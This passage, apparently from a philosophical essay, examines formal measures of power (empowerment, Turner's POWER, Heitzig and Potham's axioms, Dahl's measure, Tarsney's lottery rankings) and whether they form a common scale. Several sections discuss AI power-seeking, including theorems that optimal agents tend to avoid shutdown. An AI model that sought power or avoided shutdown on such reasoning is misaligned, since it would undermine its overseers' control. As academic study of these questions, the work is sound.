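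Modern measures of power replace "many" and "few" with exact numbers. Their inventors calculate what an agent could bring about by any means, rather than looking for an exchange rate between money and fame.

### Empowerment

Polani and two colleagues proposed a measure called empowerment in 2005. An agent's empowerment is the largest amount of information, in bits, that its actions can transmit to its own sensors through later states of its world. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) introduces the idea with the example of a corkscrew, which is better to own than not, even for someone with no bottle to open.

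The idea comes from the theory of communication. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking out one of eight equally likely possibilities takes three such questions, or three bits. The capacity of a channel, such as a telegraph line, is the most information a sender can reliably get through it per use. For empowerment, the channel is the agent's surroundings. The agent sends by acting and receives by sensing what happens afterwards.

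The formula starts from uncertainty. If the later sensor reading S takes each value s with probability p(s), the uncertainty about S is

H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s).

Let H(S|A) be the average uncertainty about S that remains for someone who knows the agent's action A. The information that the actions carry is the difference between the two, and empowerment is the largest value that this difference can take:

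E = max [H(S) − H(S|A)], over all choices of p(a),

where p(a) is how often the agent would use each action. Because of the maximum, E depends on what the agent could do and not on what it usually does. The probabilities must also describe what would happen if someone intervened to change the action. A cock that crows at dawn has no empowerment over the sun, because making it crow at midnight would not bring on the day.

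Suppose an agent can only set a lamp's switch to on or off. If the switch is reliable, the agent can choose between light and dark, and E is 1 bit. If the lamp does the opposite of the switch's setting 11 per cent of the time, knowing the setting still leaves half a bit of uncertainty about the light, so E falls to 0.5 bits. If the lamp comes on at random regardless of the setting, E is 0.

When each action has one certain result, H(S|A) is zero. The largest possible H(S) then comes from making all the reachable states equally likely, and with n reachable states this gives

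E = log₂ n.

The first demonstration of empowerment used a maze of this kind. At each step an agent can move one square north, south, east or west, or stay where it is. Far from any wall, five steps allow 5⁵ = 3,125 sequences of actions, but these lead to only 61 different squares, so E is log₂ 61, or about 5.9 bits. At the closed end of a corridor one square wide, the agent can reach only six squares in five steps, so E is about 2.6 bits.

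Salge and colleagues call empowerment universal because calculating it requires only the probabilities that connect actions with later sensor readings. The same formula applies to money in a bank account, rank in a group of chimpanzees and the sugar around a bacterium. Even if an animal's body changes completely, its old and new scores are both in bits. The lowest score, 0, means the agent has no influence on the world that it can perceive. They argue that researchers could, in principle, compare the average empowerment of different organisms.

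They also hypothesize that natural evolution increases the empowerment of organisms. To test this, they suggest evolving simulated agents for some other goal and checking whether their empowerment rises anyway. The hypothesis is close to the claim that agents of every kind tend to gain power, but it measures power in a single unit, bits. If firms also tended to gain bits of empowerment as they grew, an economist and a biologist could at least report the same sort of result.

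Empowerment does not depend on what an agent might want. A prisoner who can paint his cell in any of 1,000 shades has almost 10 bits of empowerment from the paint alone, provided he can tell the shades apart. Measures based on goals can give the shades less weight or leave them out.

### POWER

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. It models the agent's world as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. A goal is a reward function R, which assigns a number to every state. For example, a chess program might receive 1 for positions it has won and 0 for all others.

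A discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward n steps ahead by γⁿ. The optimal value V*(s, γ) is the largest expected total of discounted rewards that the agent could collect from state s under one reward function. The average of this value over a probability distribution D of reward functions indicates how well the agent could do across many goals.

This average has two faults as a measure of power. It includes the reward for the starting state, over which the agent has no control, and it usually grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Turner and colleagues therefore subtract the first reward and rescale the rest:

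POWER(s, γ) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × average over D of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

The remaining rewards have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ). Dividing the total by that sum gives a weighted average reward per step.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. An agent that cannot leave its state expects a reward of 1/2 per step, so its POWER is 1/2. If it can choose between two states and stay in the one it prefers, its POWER is the expected value of the larger of two random numbers, which is 2/3. With k such states to choose from, its POWER is k/(k + 1). An agent that can stay at home or visit a second state, but must return home after each visit, can collect the second state's reward at most every other step. At γ = 0.9, its POWER is about 0.59.

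Turner and colleagues use POWER to prove a result about the tendency to gain power: in worlds with certain symmetries, including many in which the agent can be shut down, keeping options open is optimal for most reward functions. The result supports part of the wider claim because it does not depend on whether the agent is an animal or a program. However, it assumes that the agent acts optimally, which real agents do not.

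POWER is less suitable as a common scale. Multiplying every reward by ten multiplies POWER by ten, and adding 5 to every reward adds 5 to POWER, so its zero and unit depend on the rewards. It also has no simple rule for combining situations. In the example with random rewards, a choice of 4 states gives 0.80 and a choice of 8 gives 0.89. Making both choices at once allows 32 combinations, and if each combination has its own random reward, POWER is 0.97.

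### Individual power

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) derive a measure that does have such a rule. They developed it for AI systems that would protect the power of the people around them, and do not propose it as a scale for biology or economics. But the formula contains nothing specific to humans, so someone who wants a common scale can apply it to any agent that could pursue goals.

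In their model a goal is a set of states, and the agent attains the goal by reaching any state in the set. Each agent has a goal family, which here is a list of all the goals it might have. For each goal g, the measure C(g, s) describes how well the agent can attain g from state s, on a scale from 0 to 1:

- C = 1 if s is already in g;
- C = 0 if s is a final state outside g;
- otherwise C = γ × the expected value of C in the next state.

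The expectation depends on how the agent would act if it wanted g, and on how everyone else would act.

We calculate C by working backwards from the final outcome. Suppose a firm wants a licence. It files an application this month and waits a month for the regulator, which is equally likely to approve or refuse it. C is 1 after approval and 0 after refusal. With γ = 0.9, C is 0.9 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) = 0.45 just before the decision. One month earlier, it is 0.9 × 0.45, or about 0.41. C is thus the probability of reaching the goal, reduced for delay.

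Individual power, I, combines the values of C for the whole goal family:

I = log₂ Σ C^ζ.

The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, so unreliable goals add less than their probability to the sum. With ζ = 2, a goal with C = 0.5 contributes 0.25, while a guaranteed goal contributes 1. The sum is therefore an effective number of attainable goals, and I is its logarithm. Someone who can choose between two guaranteed outcomes has a sum of 2 and a power of 1 bit. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, each with its own two possible results, has four goals with C = 0.5, which give a sum of 1 and a power of 0 bits.

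### What the first six axioms fix

Heitzig and Potham list seven axioms for individual power, I1 to I7, and prove that the formula follows from them, except for the values of ζ and the unit.

Neutrality, I1, makes the score depend only on how many goals have each value of C, not on which goals they are. I2 requires the score to change smoothly and to rise whenever any C rises. These two axioms settle Russell's examples. I2 gives more power to a person who can get everything another can, and more. I1 gives two artists equal power if one can certainly paint well but never become rich and the other can certainly become rich but never paint well. This equality rests on an assumption about how to compare a good picture with a fortune, since I1 counts each as one goal.

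I3 concerns goals that are equally attainable in two situations. If two jobs offer the same chance of learning Spanish, the size of that chance should make no difference to which job gives more power. By a theorem that the economist Gérard Debreu published in 1959, the score must then have the form

F(Σ f(C)),

where f turns each C into a contribution and F turns the total into a score.

Under axiom I4, adding an unreachable goal to the list must not change the score. It follows that f(0) = 0 and that the same f and F apply to a list of any length. This axiom is useful for a common scale because it would let an ecologist and an economist use one long list for both weeds and firms. Goals a weed cannot reach, such as winning a lawsuit, would not change its score.

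I5 favours reliability. Suppose two goals have C values of 0.4 and 0.6, and a change makes these 0.3 and 0.7. The sum is still 1, but I5 requires power to rise, because the agent can now rely more on one of the goals. So f must curve upward, as x² does. With squares, the total rises from 0.52 to 0.58.

I6 requires that reducing every C by the same proportion, as a common delay would, not change which of two situations gives more power. Most upward-curving functions fail this test. With f(x) = x + x², for example, one goal at 0.8 has a higher total than two goals at 0.48 each (1.44 to 1.42), but halving every C reverses the order (0.56 to 0.60). A power function f(x) = αx^ζ, with α positive, passes because halving every C multiplies both totals by the same factor. Logarithms and negative powers would also keep the order, but they are undefined at C = 0, the value for unreachable goals. Since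 f curves upward, ζ must be greater than 1.

Without I7, F could still be any increasing function, so the axioms rank agents from less to more power but provide no unit and no meaningful differences or ratios.

### How addition leads to the logarithm

I7 requires the power in two independent situations to add up to the power in the combined situation. Two situations are independent if nothing that happens in one affects the other. Each goal of the combined situation is a pair, with one goal from each situation.

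Let the first situation have goals with values x and the second have goals with values y. If the chance of attaining both goals in a pair is the product xy, then the pair contributes (xy)^ζ to the combined sum. Adding up over all pairs gives

Σ (xy)^ζ = (Σ x^ζ) × (Σ y^ζ).

Call the two sums on the right X and Y. The combined sum is XY, so I7 requires

F(XY) = F(X) + F(Y),

where α is set to 1 for simplicity. The only increasing functions that turn products into sums in this way are logarithms, so F(X) = λ log₂ X, with λ positive. The constant λ is a choice of unit, like the choice between metres and feet. Setting λ = 1 gives bits.

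For example, someone can move to any of 4 cities and, independently, learn any of 8 languages. If every choice is certain to succeed and we ignore discounting, the cities give log₂ 4 = 2 bits and the languages give log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Together they give 4 × 8 = 32 combinations, or log₂ 32 = 5 bits, which is the sum of the two.

Discounting makes the addition inexact. Suppose both goals in a pair are certain after one step and γ = 0.9. Each goal has C = 0.9, and the proof uses their product, 0.81, as the exact value for the pair. But the agent attains both goals in the same step, so the recursion gives the pair C = 0.9. With ζ = 2, the two situations have about 1.7 and 2.7 bits, which add up to 4.4, while the combined situation has 4.7. With γ = 0.99, the gap shrinks to about 0.03 bits, so addition is a good approximation for patient agents.

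Within that limit, the axioms give the numbers a definite meaning. Zero bits means that the effective number of attainable goals is one, as when a single outcome is certain whatever the agent does. Each additional bit doubles that number, whether the agent had four effective goals before or four million. Independent powers add, and because only the unit can change, power would be on a ratio scale, as mass is.

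The ratio scale depends on the decision to add. Someone who preferred to multiply could drop the logarithm and report 4, 8 and 32 for the same example, which would convey the same information. The same is true of length, so this is a weaker objection than it may seem. Surveyors could give every length as a power of 2 and multiply when they lay rods end to end, but nobody doubts for that reason that length is a quantity.

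### What the user must supply

The axioms leave four things open, and each can change which of two agents comes out ahead.

The choice of goal family has the largest effect. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that POWER has a similar weakness. If the distribution contains only one reward function, and that function rewards being shut down, then being shut down gives the most POWER. They respond by proving results that hold for most distributions. Heitzig and Potham warn that their list of goals can distort the score, for instance when it contains many small variations of some goals and few of others. They suggest treating every state in the model as a possible goal, which could avoid the need for a separate list.

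**The exponent ζ** determines how much reliability matters. Suppose one agent has 2 certain goals, worth 1 bit, and another has 6 goals with C = 0.6 each. The second agent is slightly ahead at 1.1 bits if ζ = 2, but has only 0.4 bits if ζ = 3.

Heitzig and Potham favour ζ = 2, partly for symmetry. If an agent can make any of k outcomes certain, it has log₂ k bits, which they interpret as the agent having all the power and nature none. If every outcome has probability 1/k whatever the agent does, they interpret this as nature having all the power. The formula then gives (1 − ζ) log₂ k, which equals −log₂ k only when ζ is 2. The argument is neat, but readers who do not see chance as the agent's rival have little reason to accept it.

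The discount determines how much distant goals count relative to near ones. Suppose one agent has 3 goals that are certain after one step, and another has 8 that are certain after ten steps. With ζ = 2 and γ = 0.99, the second agent has more power, at 2.7 bits to 1.6. With γ = 0.9, the first has more, at 1.3 bits to roughly 0. The length of a step also matters, because a discount of 0.9 per minute describes a very different agent from a discount of 0.9 per year. Anyone comparing a bacterium with a firm would have to decide whether to use the same time scale for both.

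**The model of behaviour** describes how the agent would pursue each goal and what others would do meanwhile. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), which presents an earlier version of the theory, models habits, social norms, limited rationality and beliefs about other people.

These details can make a person's measured power fall as their options increase. Suppose a person choosing from a menu of k items tends to choose the one they want, but makes more mistakes as the menu grows. In one standard model of such mistakes, the chance of choosing correctly is e^β/(e^β + k − 1), where β measures how rational the person is. With β = 3, ζ = 2 and no discounting, power falls from 2.4 bits for a menu of 19 items to 1.5 bits for a menu of 100. Empowerment, which assumes no such mistakes, would rise from 4.2 bits to 6.6.

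### Defining a scale and measuring a quantity

Anyone who accepts the axioms and knows the values of C must calculate power by this formula. But unlike Perrin's experiments, which gave evidence about grains and gases themselves, the axioms do not show that weeds and firms have a property in common.

In 2025 Heitzig and Potham used the same logarithm but called the choice "somewhat arbitrary". By August 2026 they had derived it from I7. The proof improved the justification without any new observation of people or machines. By contrast, when Perrin and his students measured displacements, they learned something they could not have derived from any definition of Avogadro's number.

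A defender of the common scale can reply that definitions usually come before measurements. Nobody could have measured N before someone had said what it was the number of, and the rule that lengths add does not tell us the length of anything. The axioms likewise define power without measuring it. The values of C still have to be found, and they are matters of fact.

C is also promising to measure because, apart from the discount, it is a probability. A probability of 0.8 means the same to an ecologist as to an economist, and each can estimate it without knowing the other's field. Probabilities of success could convert many kinds of observations into bits, playing the role for power that the gas constant and the Faraday constant played for N.

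People would also notice some errors in measurements of C. If a model gives a firm a 50 per cent chance of obtaining a licence, but regulators approve one such application in ten, the model is wrong, and so is any score calculated from it. Two teams using the same goal family, exponent, discount and clock could also estimate the same firm's chances separately, one from court records and the other from interviews with managers. If their results differed by several bits, they would be disagreeing about the same quantity.

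This is a good reply to the objection that the scale is only a definition, but it leaves a practical problem. C describes how well an agent would do if it pursued each goal, and most agents pursue few of the goals on any long list. An experimenter can put food in different corners of a cage and count how often a rat finds it, but nobody can make a firm pursue a thousand different goals from the same starting point. Most of a firm's values of C would therefore have to come from a model.

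The scale also depends on a shared list of goals more than N ever depended on any comparable choice. Choosing a different mole changes every value of N by the same known factor, but researchers with different lists of goals have no such factor to convert between their results, and may disagree about which of two agents has more power. Treating every state as a goal would give them a common rule for making the list, though the count would still depend on how finely each model divides the world into states.

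## The case that power can only be ranked, and only in part

POWER and individual power both depend on goals that somebody has to choose. A more cautious position accepts only comparisons that hold whatever the goals. A free woman has more power than the same woman in a locked cell, because she can do everything she could do in the cell and more. But on this view, there is no fact about which agent has more power in many other pairs. A ranking that leaves some pairs unranked is a partial order, and it has no unit that two fields could use to report an amount of power.

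### Dahl's measure

*The Concept of Power*, by the political scientist Robert Dahl (1957), treats power as a relation between people, in which A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. A policeman who makes drivers turn left where most would otherwise go straight has power over them, but a man on a street corner who commands them to keep to the right has none, since they would do so anyway.

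Dahl measured this power as a difference between two conditional probabilities:

M = P(B responds | A acts) − P(B responds | A does not act).

Suppose the Senate will raise taxes with probability 0.4 if the President appeals for the increase on television, and 0.1 if he does not. Then M, the difference between the two probabilities, is 0.3. A professor might raise the chance that a student reads a book over the holidays from 0.01 to 0.99 by threatening to fail him otherwise, which gives an M of 0.98. If A makes no difference, M is 0. M is negative if A's request makes the response less likely, as when a father asks his son to stay home and mow the lawn, and the boy goes swimming when he would otherwise have stayed home.

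Dahl separated four elements of one actor A's power over another actor B. The base is everything A can draw on, such as a president's veto, patronage and charm. The means are what A does with the base, such as threatening a veto or promising a judgeship. The scope is the set of responses A can get from B, such as passing a bill or killing it. The amount, M, is how much A's action changes the probability of B's response.

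For one response from one group of people, M is a valid measure on a ratio scale. Comparing power becomes difficult when the responses or the people differ. Dahl could get each of ten students to come to an examination on a Friday afternoon when they would rather have left town. The New Haven police could stop about half of the students who parked near his office from overstaying the time limit. He thought the question of whether he or the police had more power had no answer, because there is no valid way to combine scope, the number of people and the change in probability into a single scale.

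Dahl did allow a ranking when two actors are equal on two of the three measures and one is ahead on the third. Even then, only the change in probability is easy to compare. If Dahl can get his son to bathe and brush his teeth every evening, and his neighbour can get his own son to serve him breakfast in bed, it is not obvious whose scope, or set of responses he can bring about, is larger. The strictest rule would call one actor's scope larger only if it contains every response in the other's and at least one more. Numbers of people are also difficult to compare, since influence over 49 undergraduates is hardly equal to influence over 49 senators.

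Dahl calls two actors comparable when the actors themselves, their means, the people they influence and the responses are all comparable. He looked for general properties that would guarantee this and concluded that there are none. He therefore left "comparable" undefined, for researchers to settle according to their purpose, as biologists do when they decide which animals belong in one class. Comparing a British prime minister's power over tax laws with an American president's seems sensible, but comparing it with the president's power over foreign policy seems pointless, because no theory would gain from the result.

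### Thirty-four senators

Dahl and two colleagues tried the idea on the 34 senators who served continuously from early 1946 to late 1954, to rank their influence on foreign policy and, separately, on taxes and the economy. For a pair of senators, they looked at the votes on which the two disagreed. For example, George ranked above Knowland if bills passed more often when George voted for them and Knowland against than when Knowland voted for them and George against. The team tabulated 158 of the 561 possible pairs for foreign policy and 206 for taxes and the economy.

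The two rankings differed a great deal. McCarran came last on foreign policy and seventh on taxes. Magnuson tied for first on foreign policy but was near the bottom on taxes. George came fifth on foreign policy and first on taxes. Because George ranks above McCarran in both areas, George outranks McCarran however we weight them. Magnuson outranks McCarran only if foreign policy counts for enough, and Dahl's definition of power does not settle how much weight foreign policy should get.

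Dahl found the same pattern in his later study of New Haven. Baldwin recounts in *The Faces of Power Revisited* that different people were most influential in urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations. Baldwin adds that Dahl once showed how to derive some 14,000 types of influence. Dahl also welcomed the economist John Harsanyi's proposal to count the cost of using power as a further dimension.

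Each new dimension makes it harder for one actor to be ahead on all of them. Suppose the dimensions are unrelated and either of two actors is equally likely to lead on each. The chance that one of them leads on every dimension is then 1 in 4 with three dimensions and 1 in 512 with ten. Real dimensions are related, since money helps with many things, so the true chances are higher.

Another weakness of the Senate rankings is that Dahl's team knew how senators voted but not what they did beforehand. A senator who always correctly predicted the majority's vote and joined it would rank highest without influencing anybody, which Dahl called the problem of the chameleon. The formula can also miss power. If a company drops a plan because it expects the minister to object, M is 0, since the minister's action makes no difference after the company has dropped the plan. According to Baldwin, Dahl revised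 his definition in 1976 to cover A's preferences as well as A's actions, partly to deal with such cases.

Dahl ended his 1957 article with an imaginary dialogue. One speaker doubts that power is a single concept like mass in physics, and proposes to speak of "Power 1", "Power 2" and so on, one for each method of measuring it. The other replies that the definition of M is still useful for finding faults in the working measures. The definition does make the fault obvious in the case of the chameleon, but it doesn't help compare Magnuson with McCarran, because even perfect data about both men would leave open how to weigh foreign policy against taxes.

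### Four ways to rank sets of lotteries

Dahl's doubts came from examples, and a recent argument in decision theory makes them more exact. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) asks what we can predict about an agent, such as a future AI system, when we know nothing about its final goals. He asks whether power is a convergent instrumental goal, meaning something useful for most final goals.

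Tarsney's agents face a finite list of at least three possible outcomes. An agent gives each outcome a utility between 0 and 1 and acts to maximise its expected utility, the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities. A lottery assigns a probability to each outcome. An agent chooses one lottery, from the set available in its situation, by choosing how to act. Tarsney treats a larger set as more power.

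He represents ignorance with a random agent whose utilities come from an unknown probability distribution. The distribution must stay the same when outcomes are swapped, give some probability to every region of possible utilities, and give zero probability to an agent that values all outcomes equally. Many distributions meet these conditions.

A ranking of situations is weakly convergent if, under every such distribution, a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked of two situations as the lower-ranked. It is strictly convergent if the agent is always more likely to choose the higher-ranked.

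The possible lotteries over three outcomes form a triangle. Each corner represents certainty of one outcome, and the centre represents an equal chance of each. The lotteries available to an agent cover a region of this triangle, and Tarsney compares these regions in four ways.

The simplest ranking is inclusion, where one patch contains the whole of another. This ranking is strictly convergent because the larger patch offers everything the smaller one does, plus extra lotteries that some agents will want. Other agents will not care about the extra lotteries and may choose either patch.

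Interiority is a stricter condition, which requires the smaller patch to lie inside the larger one without touching its edge. The larger patch then always contains a lottery that an agent prefers to its favorite in the smaller patch, because a little probability can be moved from a worse outcome to a better one. A random agent will therefore choose the larger patch with probability 1.

Permuted inclusion lets us turn or flip the smaller patch, by relabelling the corners of the triangle, before checking whether it fits. The idea is that power should not depend on which outcomes an agent can bring about. This ranking is only weakly convergent. Suppose the first option is a lottery that gives outcomes X, Y and Z with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and the second is a choice between the lotteries (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). If we swap X and Y, the first option's lottery becomes one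 of the second's, so the second option ranks higher. But an agent that prefers X to Y will take the first option, and an agent that prefers Y to X will take the second. The two preferences are equally likely.

Under permuted interiority, the turned or flipped patch must fit inside without touching the edge. This restores strict convergence.

These rankings cover some important cases. A dead agent has only one lottery, and it could usually have had the same one by surviving and doing nothing, so survival ranks at least as high as death. Free information also ranks at least as high as ignorance, because an agent can always ignore what it learns. But Tarsney concedes that most real choices close off some possibilities and leave others open. A student who trains as a doctor gives up some options that a law student keeps, and vice versa.

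### No complete ranking predicts choice

Tarsney proves that no complete ranking, one that ranks every pair, can be even weakly convergent. An example with four outcomes is enough to make the whole argument.

A ministry will send a civil servant to one of four cities by lottery. The ministry lets her change the lottery in one of two ways. She can remove one city, which leaves each of the others with a 1/3 chance, or she can raise one city's chance to 1/2, which leaves each of the others with 1/6.

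If she dislikes only one city, she gives it a utility of 0 and the others 1. Striking off that city gives her an expected utility of 1, while loading the lottery towards a city she likes gives 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 5/6. If she wants only one city, she gives it 1 and the others 0. Striking off one of the others then gives her 1/3, while loading the lottery towards the city she wants gives 1/2.

| | She dislikes only one city | She wants only one city |
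|---|---|---|
| Strike off a city | 1 | 1/3 |
| Load the lottery | 5/6 | 1/2 |

The following two distributions of utilities both meet Tarsney's three conditions. In the first, 99 per cent of civil servants dislike only one city, which is equally likely to be any of the four, and the other 1 per cent have utilities spread evenly over all the possibilities. The second is the same except that the 99 per cent want only one city. A random civil servant is at least 99 per cent likely to strike off a city under the first distribution, and at least 99 per cent likely to load the lottery under the second.

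A complete ranking must put striking off above loading, below it, or level with it. The second distribution rules out putting it above, because nearly everyone there loads the lottery. The first distribution rules out putting it below. A tie fails too, since it predicts that the two choices are equally likely.

The result does not depend on such extreme tastes. Call her utilities a, b, c and d, from the worst city to the best. Striking off gives (b + c + d)/3 and loading gives d/2 + (a + b + c)/6, so striking off is better exactly when

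b + c > a + d.

The deciding factor is whether the two middle cities are, on average, closer to the best or to the worst. Tarsney calls people easy to please if they find most outcomes nearly as good as the best. Such people mainly want protection against the few bad ones, while hard-to-please people want to raise the chances of the few outcomes they value.

Geometry also shows why neither option is larger. The lotteries over four outcomes form a tetrahedron, a solid with four corners. Each of the civil servant's options fills a smaller tetrahedron in the middle of it. These two are the same size but point in opposite directions.

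### What a complete measure can still do

Tarsney's proof still allows a number to be defined for every situation, and he mentions one himself. It is the highest probability that the agent could give an event, such as "the city is on the coast", averaged over all possible events. With four cities there are 16 events, counting the impossible one and the certain one, and both of the civil servant's options score 31/48, or about 0.65. Empowerment also gives each option a number, about 0.42 bits for striking off a city and 0.21 for loading the lottery. By this measure striking off confers twice as much power, even though a civil servant who wants only one city will load the lottery.

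A defender of the common scale could answer that a measure of ability need not predict choices. A car's top speed is a sound measurement even though many buyers do not care about it. This is a fair point, but people who hope to find power-seeking in weeds, firms and programs usually explain it by saying that power is useful for almost any goal. If agents with many ordinary goals have reason to choose the option with the lower score, that explanation fails for the quantity being measured. Scores might still rise in every field, but something else would have to explain why.

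Another reply is that Tarsney's test is too strict, because a single strange distribution of goals can rule out a ranking. Anyone who makes this reply has to say which distributions are reasonable, which already requires some knowledge of the agents' goals.

### Absolute power

Some comparisons pass Tarsney's test easily. An agent has absolute power if it can bring about any outcome with probability 1. The civil servant would have it if she could pick her city. Her set of lotteries would then be the whole tetrahedron, which contains every other set, so no other situation could give her more power.

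Nobody has quite this much power, but coming close is nearly as good. Suppose she can give any city a probability of 0.97, leaving 0.01 for each of the others. Every civil servant who is not indifferent between the cities would do better with this power than with loading the lottery. It does not formally outrank the right to strike off a city, since someone who dislikes only one city gets 0.99 instead of 1. But no civil servant would lose more than 0.01 by having near-absolute power instead of that right, and one who wants only one city would gain 0.64.

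Tarsney concludes that rankings of power may predict a good deal about agents with a real chance of near-absolute power. They predict much less in a world like the present one, where even the strongest agents have rivals and gaining power means giving up other things. Weeds and firms face the same rivalry and trade-offs, so the comparisons that interest biologists and economists are mostly difficult ones.

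One person's absolute power in this sense need not reduce anyone else's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza together who are all so deferential that any of them could decide the toppings by making a suggestion, so each of them has absolute power over the pizza.

### Choosing a distribution of goals

Numerical values can be calculated again if the distribution of goals is known. If the utilities of the four cities are independent and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely, b + c is equally likely to be above or below a + d, so the civil servant chooses each option with probability 1/2. Tarsney notes that a precise distribution allows such a calculation for any choice.

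In economics, *Power and freedom in mechanisms* (Basteck and Lojkine, 2025) reaches a similar result by another route. It studies rules that turn people's stated preferences into an outcome, such as a vote or a system for allocating flats, and in which nobody can gain by lying. A person's menu is the set of outcomes she could get by changing her stated preferences while everyone else's stay the same. Under a mild assumption, her menu under one rule always contains her menu under another if and only if the first rule leaves her at least as well off as the second, whatever anyone's preferences are. If her menu under the first rule lacked an outcome that the second offered, she would be worse off under the first whenever she liked that outcome best.

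This leaves many menus unranked, so Basteck and Lojkine also count the options. Counting ranks every pair of menus, and the ranking matches welfare if the person is equally likely to have any order of preference. With five possible flats, a menu of two contains her favourite with probability 2/5 and a menu of three with probability 3/5. But if nearly everyone prefers the same flat, a menu of two that includes it is better than a menu of three without it.

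*Equality of Opportunity and Opportunity Pluralism* (2024) follows the economist Kenneth Arrow in treating people as uncertain about their own future tastes. If the distribution of those tastes is known, a set of options has a numerical value for the person who will choose from it. The distribution therefore has a clear meaning for people, but it is harder to see what it would mean for a weed.

Letting each field supply its own distribution is one way to try to save the common scale, but two fields could then rank the same options in opposite orders. Suppose economists assume that a firm finds each of four outcomes acceptable with probability 0.8, independently, and ecologists assume 0.2 for a plant. Acceptable outcomes have a utility of 1 and the rest 0, and both groups exclude cases where all four outcomes have the same utility. The firm and the plant each have the civil servant's two options,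 and each option's score is its average expected utility when the agent makes the best use of it. For the firm, striking off scores 0.88 and loading 0.78. For the plant, striking off scores 0.45 and loading 0.56.

The firm and the plant have the same abilities, yet striking off scores almost twice as high for the firm as for the plant, and the order of the two options reverses. Changing the unit or zero can't reconcile the two fields, because that never reverses an order. Each field has a usable scale, but their disagreement about power has become one about which distribution to use.

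The fields also cannot avoid the problem by agreeing to treat all outcomes alike. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) shows why with an example aimed at the theorems of Turner and colleagues. Thorstad replaces their shutdown state, a single inescapable state, with Dreamland, an inescapable network of many states where the agent can only do harmless things such as count sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, most reward functions favour going there, whereas most favoured avoiding the shutdown state. With independent random rewards, for example, a free choice among 99 states of Dreamland has a POWER of 0.99, while the single shutdown state has 0.5.

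A sensible agent would presumably find all the states of Dreamland about equally dull. One could therefore object that they should count as one outcome, an objection that rests on a judgement about what the agent values. Basteck and Lojkine make a similar judgement when they merge outcomes if a person would be indifferent between them under every preference she might have. For example, a blue car and a red car count as one option if she could never care about the colour. Applying this rule requires knowing which preferences are possible.

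Thorstad also doubts that swapping an agent's values tells us much about real agents. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and he does not think he could easily have had the opposite values. Tarsney, however, uses his random agent to represent an observer's ignorance, and he leaves open how closely real agents' goals resemble random ones.

The best hope for a common scale is therefore to find out what agents' goals are. A biologist scoring a plant's power might put nearly all the weight on leaving offspring, and an economist scoring a firm's power might put most of it on profit. Both choices are defensible, and evidence could improve them. But the plant's score would then mostly measure its prospects of spreading, and the firm's score its prospects of making money. If both scores rose, the researchers would have learned that the plant had become better at spreading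 and the firm better at making money, which they could have reported without a scale of power.

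## The case that agreement across fields needs no common number

Perhaps the ecologist and the economist do not need to report the same quantity. If each found, using a ranking suited to their own field, that agents tend to gain power, their agreement could count as evidence. This would be the broader kind of agreement that Whewell described decades before Perrin, without Perrin's requirement that separate methods arrive at one value.

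### What Whewell meant by consilience

In *The Philosophy of the Inductive Sciences, Founded upon Their History*, Whewell distinguishes ordinary successful prediction from consilience, in which a hypothesis also fits a quite different kind of fact that nobody had in mind when devising it. Ancient astronomers explained the motions of the planets with epicycles, circles whose centres move along other circles, and predicted eclipses correctly, although the planets do not move that way. A false hypothesis can succeed with the kind of facts it was designed to fit, but Whewell thought it could not achieve consilience.

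His examples from optics show the difference. Newton supposed that particles of light alternate between "fits" in which a surface transmits them easily and fits in which it reflects them easily. He devised this idea to explain the colours of thin films, and it did, but it could not explain the fringes at the edges of shadows. The theory of interference, in which waves of light reinforce or cancel one another, started from the fringes and then explained the colours of thin films better than the fits had. To explain why Iceland spar, a clear crystal, splits one ray into two, Christiaan Huygens proposed that light spreads through it in spheroidal waves. Augustin Fresnel's later version of the theory also gave the correct polarization of both rays, which had puzzled earlier mathematicians.

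Neither case depends on measuring a common constant. Whewell also held that facts could be definite without being numerical. One such fact is that a ray of light has "sides", as polarization shows.

But Whewell valued numbers where he could get them. One of his cases closely resembles Perrin's: Thomas Young calculated the wavelength of light from the fringes of shadows, and the result nearly matched the one from thin films. In his history of science, Whewell praised Newton for calculating the size of effects such as the tides as well as their general nature. Newton had also put his hypothesis about the moon aside because of a numerical mismatch. It required the moon to fall sixteen feet from a straight path in a certain time, but his first calculation gave thirteen. The hypothesis would have passed a test of direction alone, because the moon does fall towards the earth.

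Two results can agree on the form of a law, which is more than agreeing on direction but less than agreeing on amount. Whewell, in *The Inductive Epoch of Newton*, divides universal gravitation into five propositions. The first is that the sun's pull on different planets falls off as the square of their distance, and the second is that its pull on a single planet varies in the same way as the planet's distance from the sun changes. The exponent, 2, is the same in miles as in kilometres, so two astronomers could compare exponents without agreeing on a unit of distance or force.

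Whewell was too optimistic when he claimed that consilience had never supported a hypothesis that later proved false. The wave theory of light, which he admired, included an ether, a medium thought to fill all space. Physicists abandoned the ether in the twentieth century.

### The ancestry of whales

Biologists believe that living things share ancestors largely because different kinds of evidence point to the same relationships. In 1859, Charles Darwin drew on fossils, anatomy, embryos and the places where species live, though no measured constant connects all four.

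Whales are a good example. For much of the twentieth century, many palaeontologists linked whales to mesonychids, an extinct group of hoofed predators, because early whales had similar teeth. In the 1990s, DNA comparisons instead placed whales beside hippopotamuses, among the even-toed hoofed mammals, which also include cattle and pigs. In 2001, two teams described early fossil whales with the double-pulley ankle bones typical of even-toed mammals. DNA and ankle bones have no unit in common, but both placed whales in the same group. The two kinds of evidence might easily have conflicted, as the evidence from teeth and DNA had.

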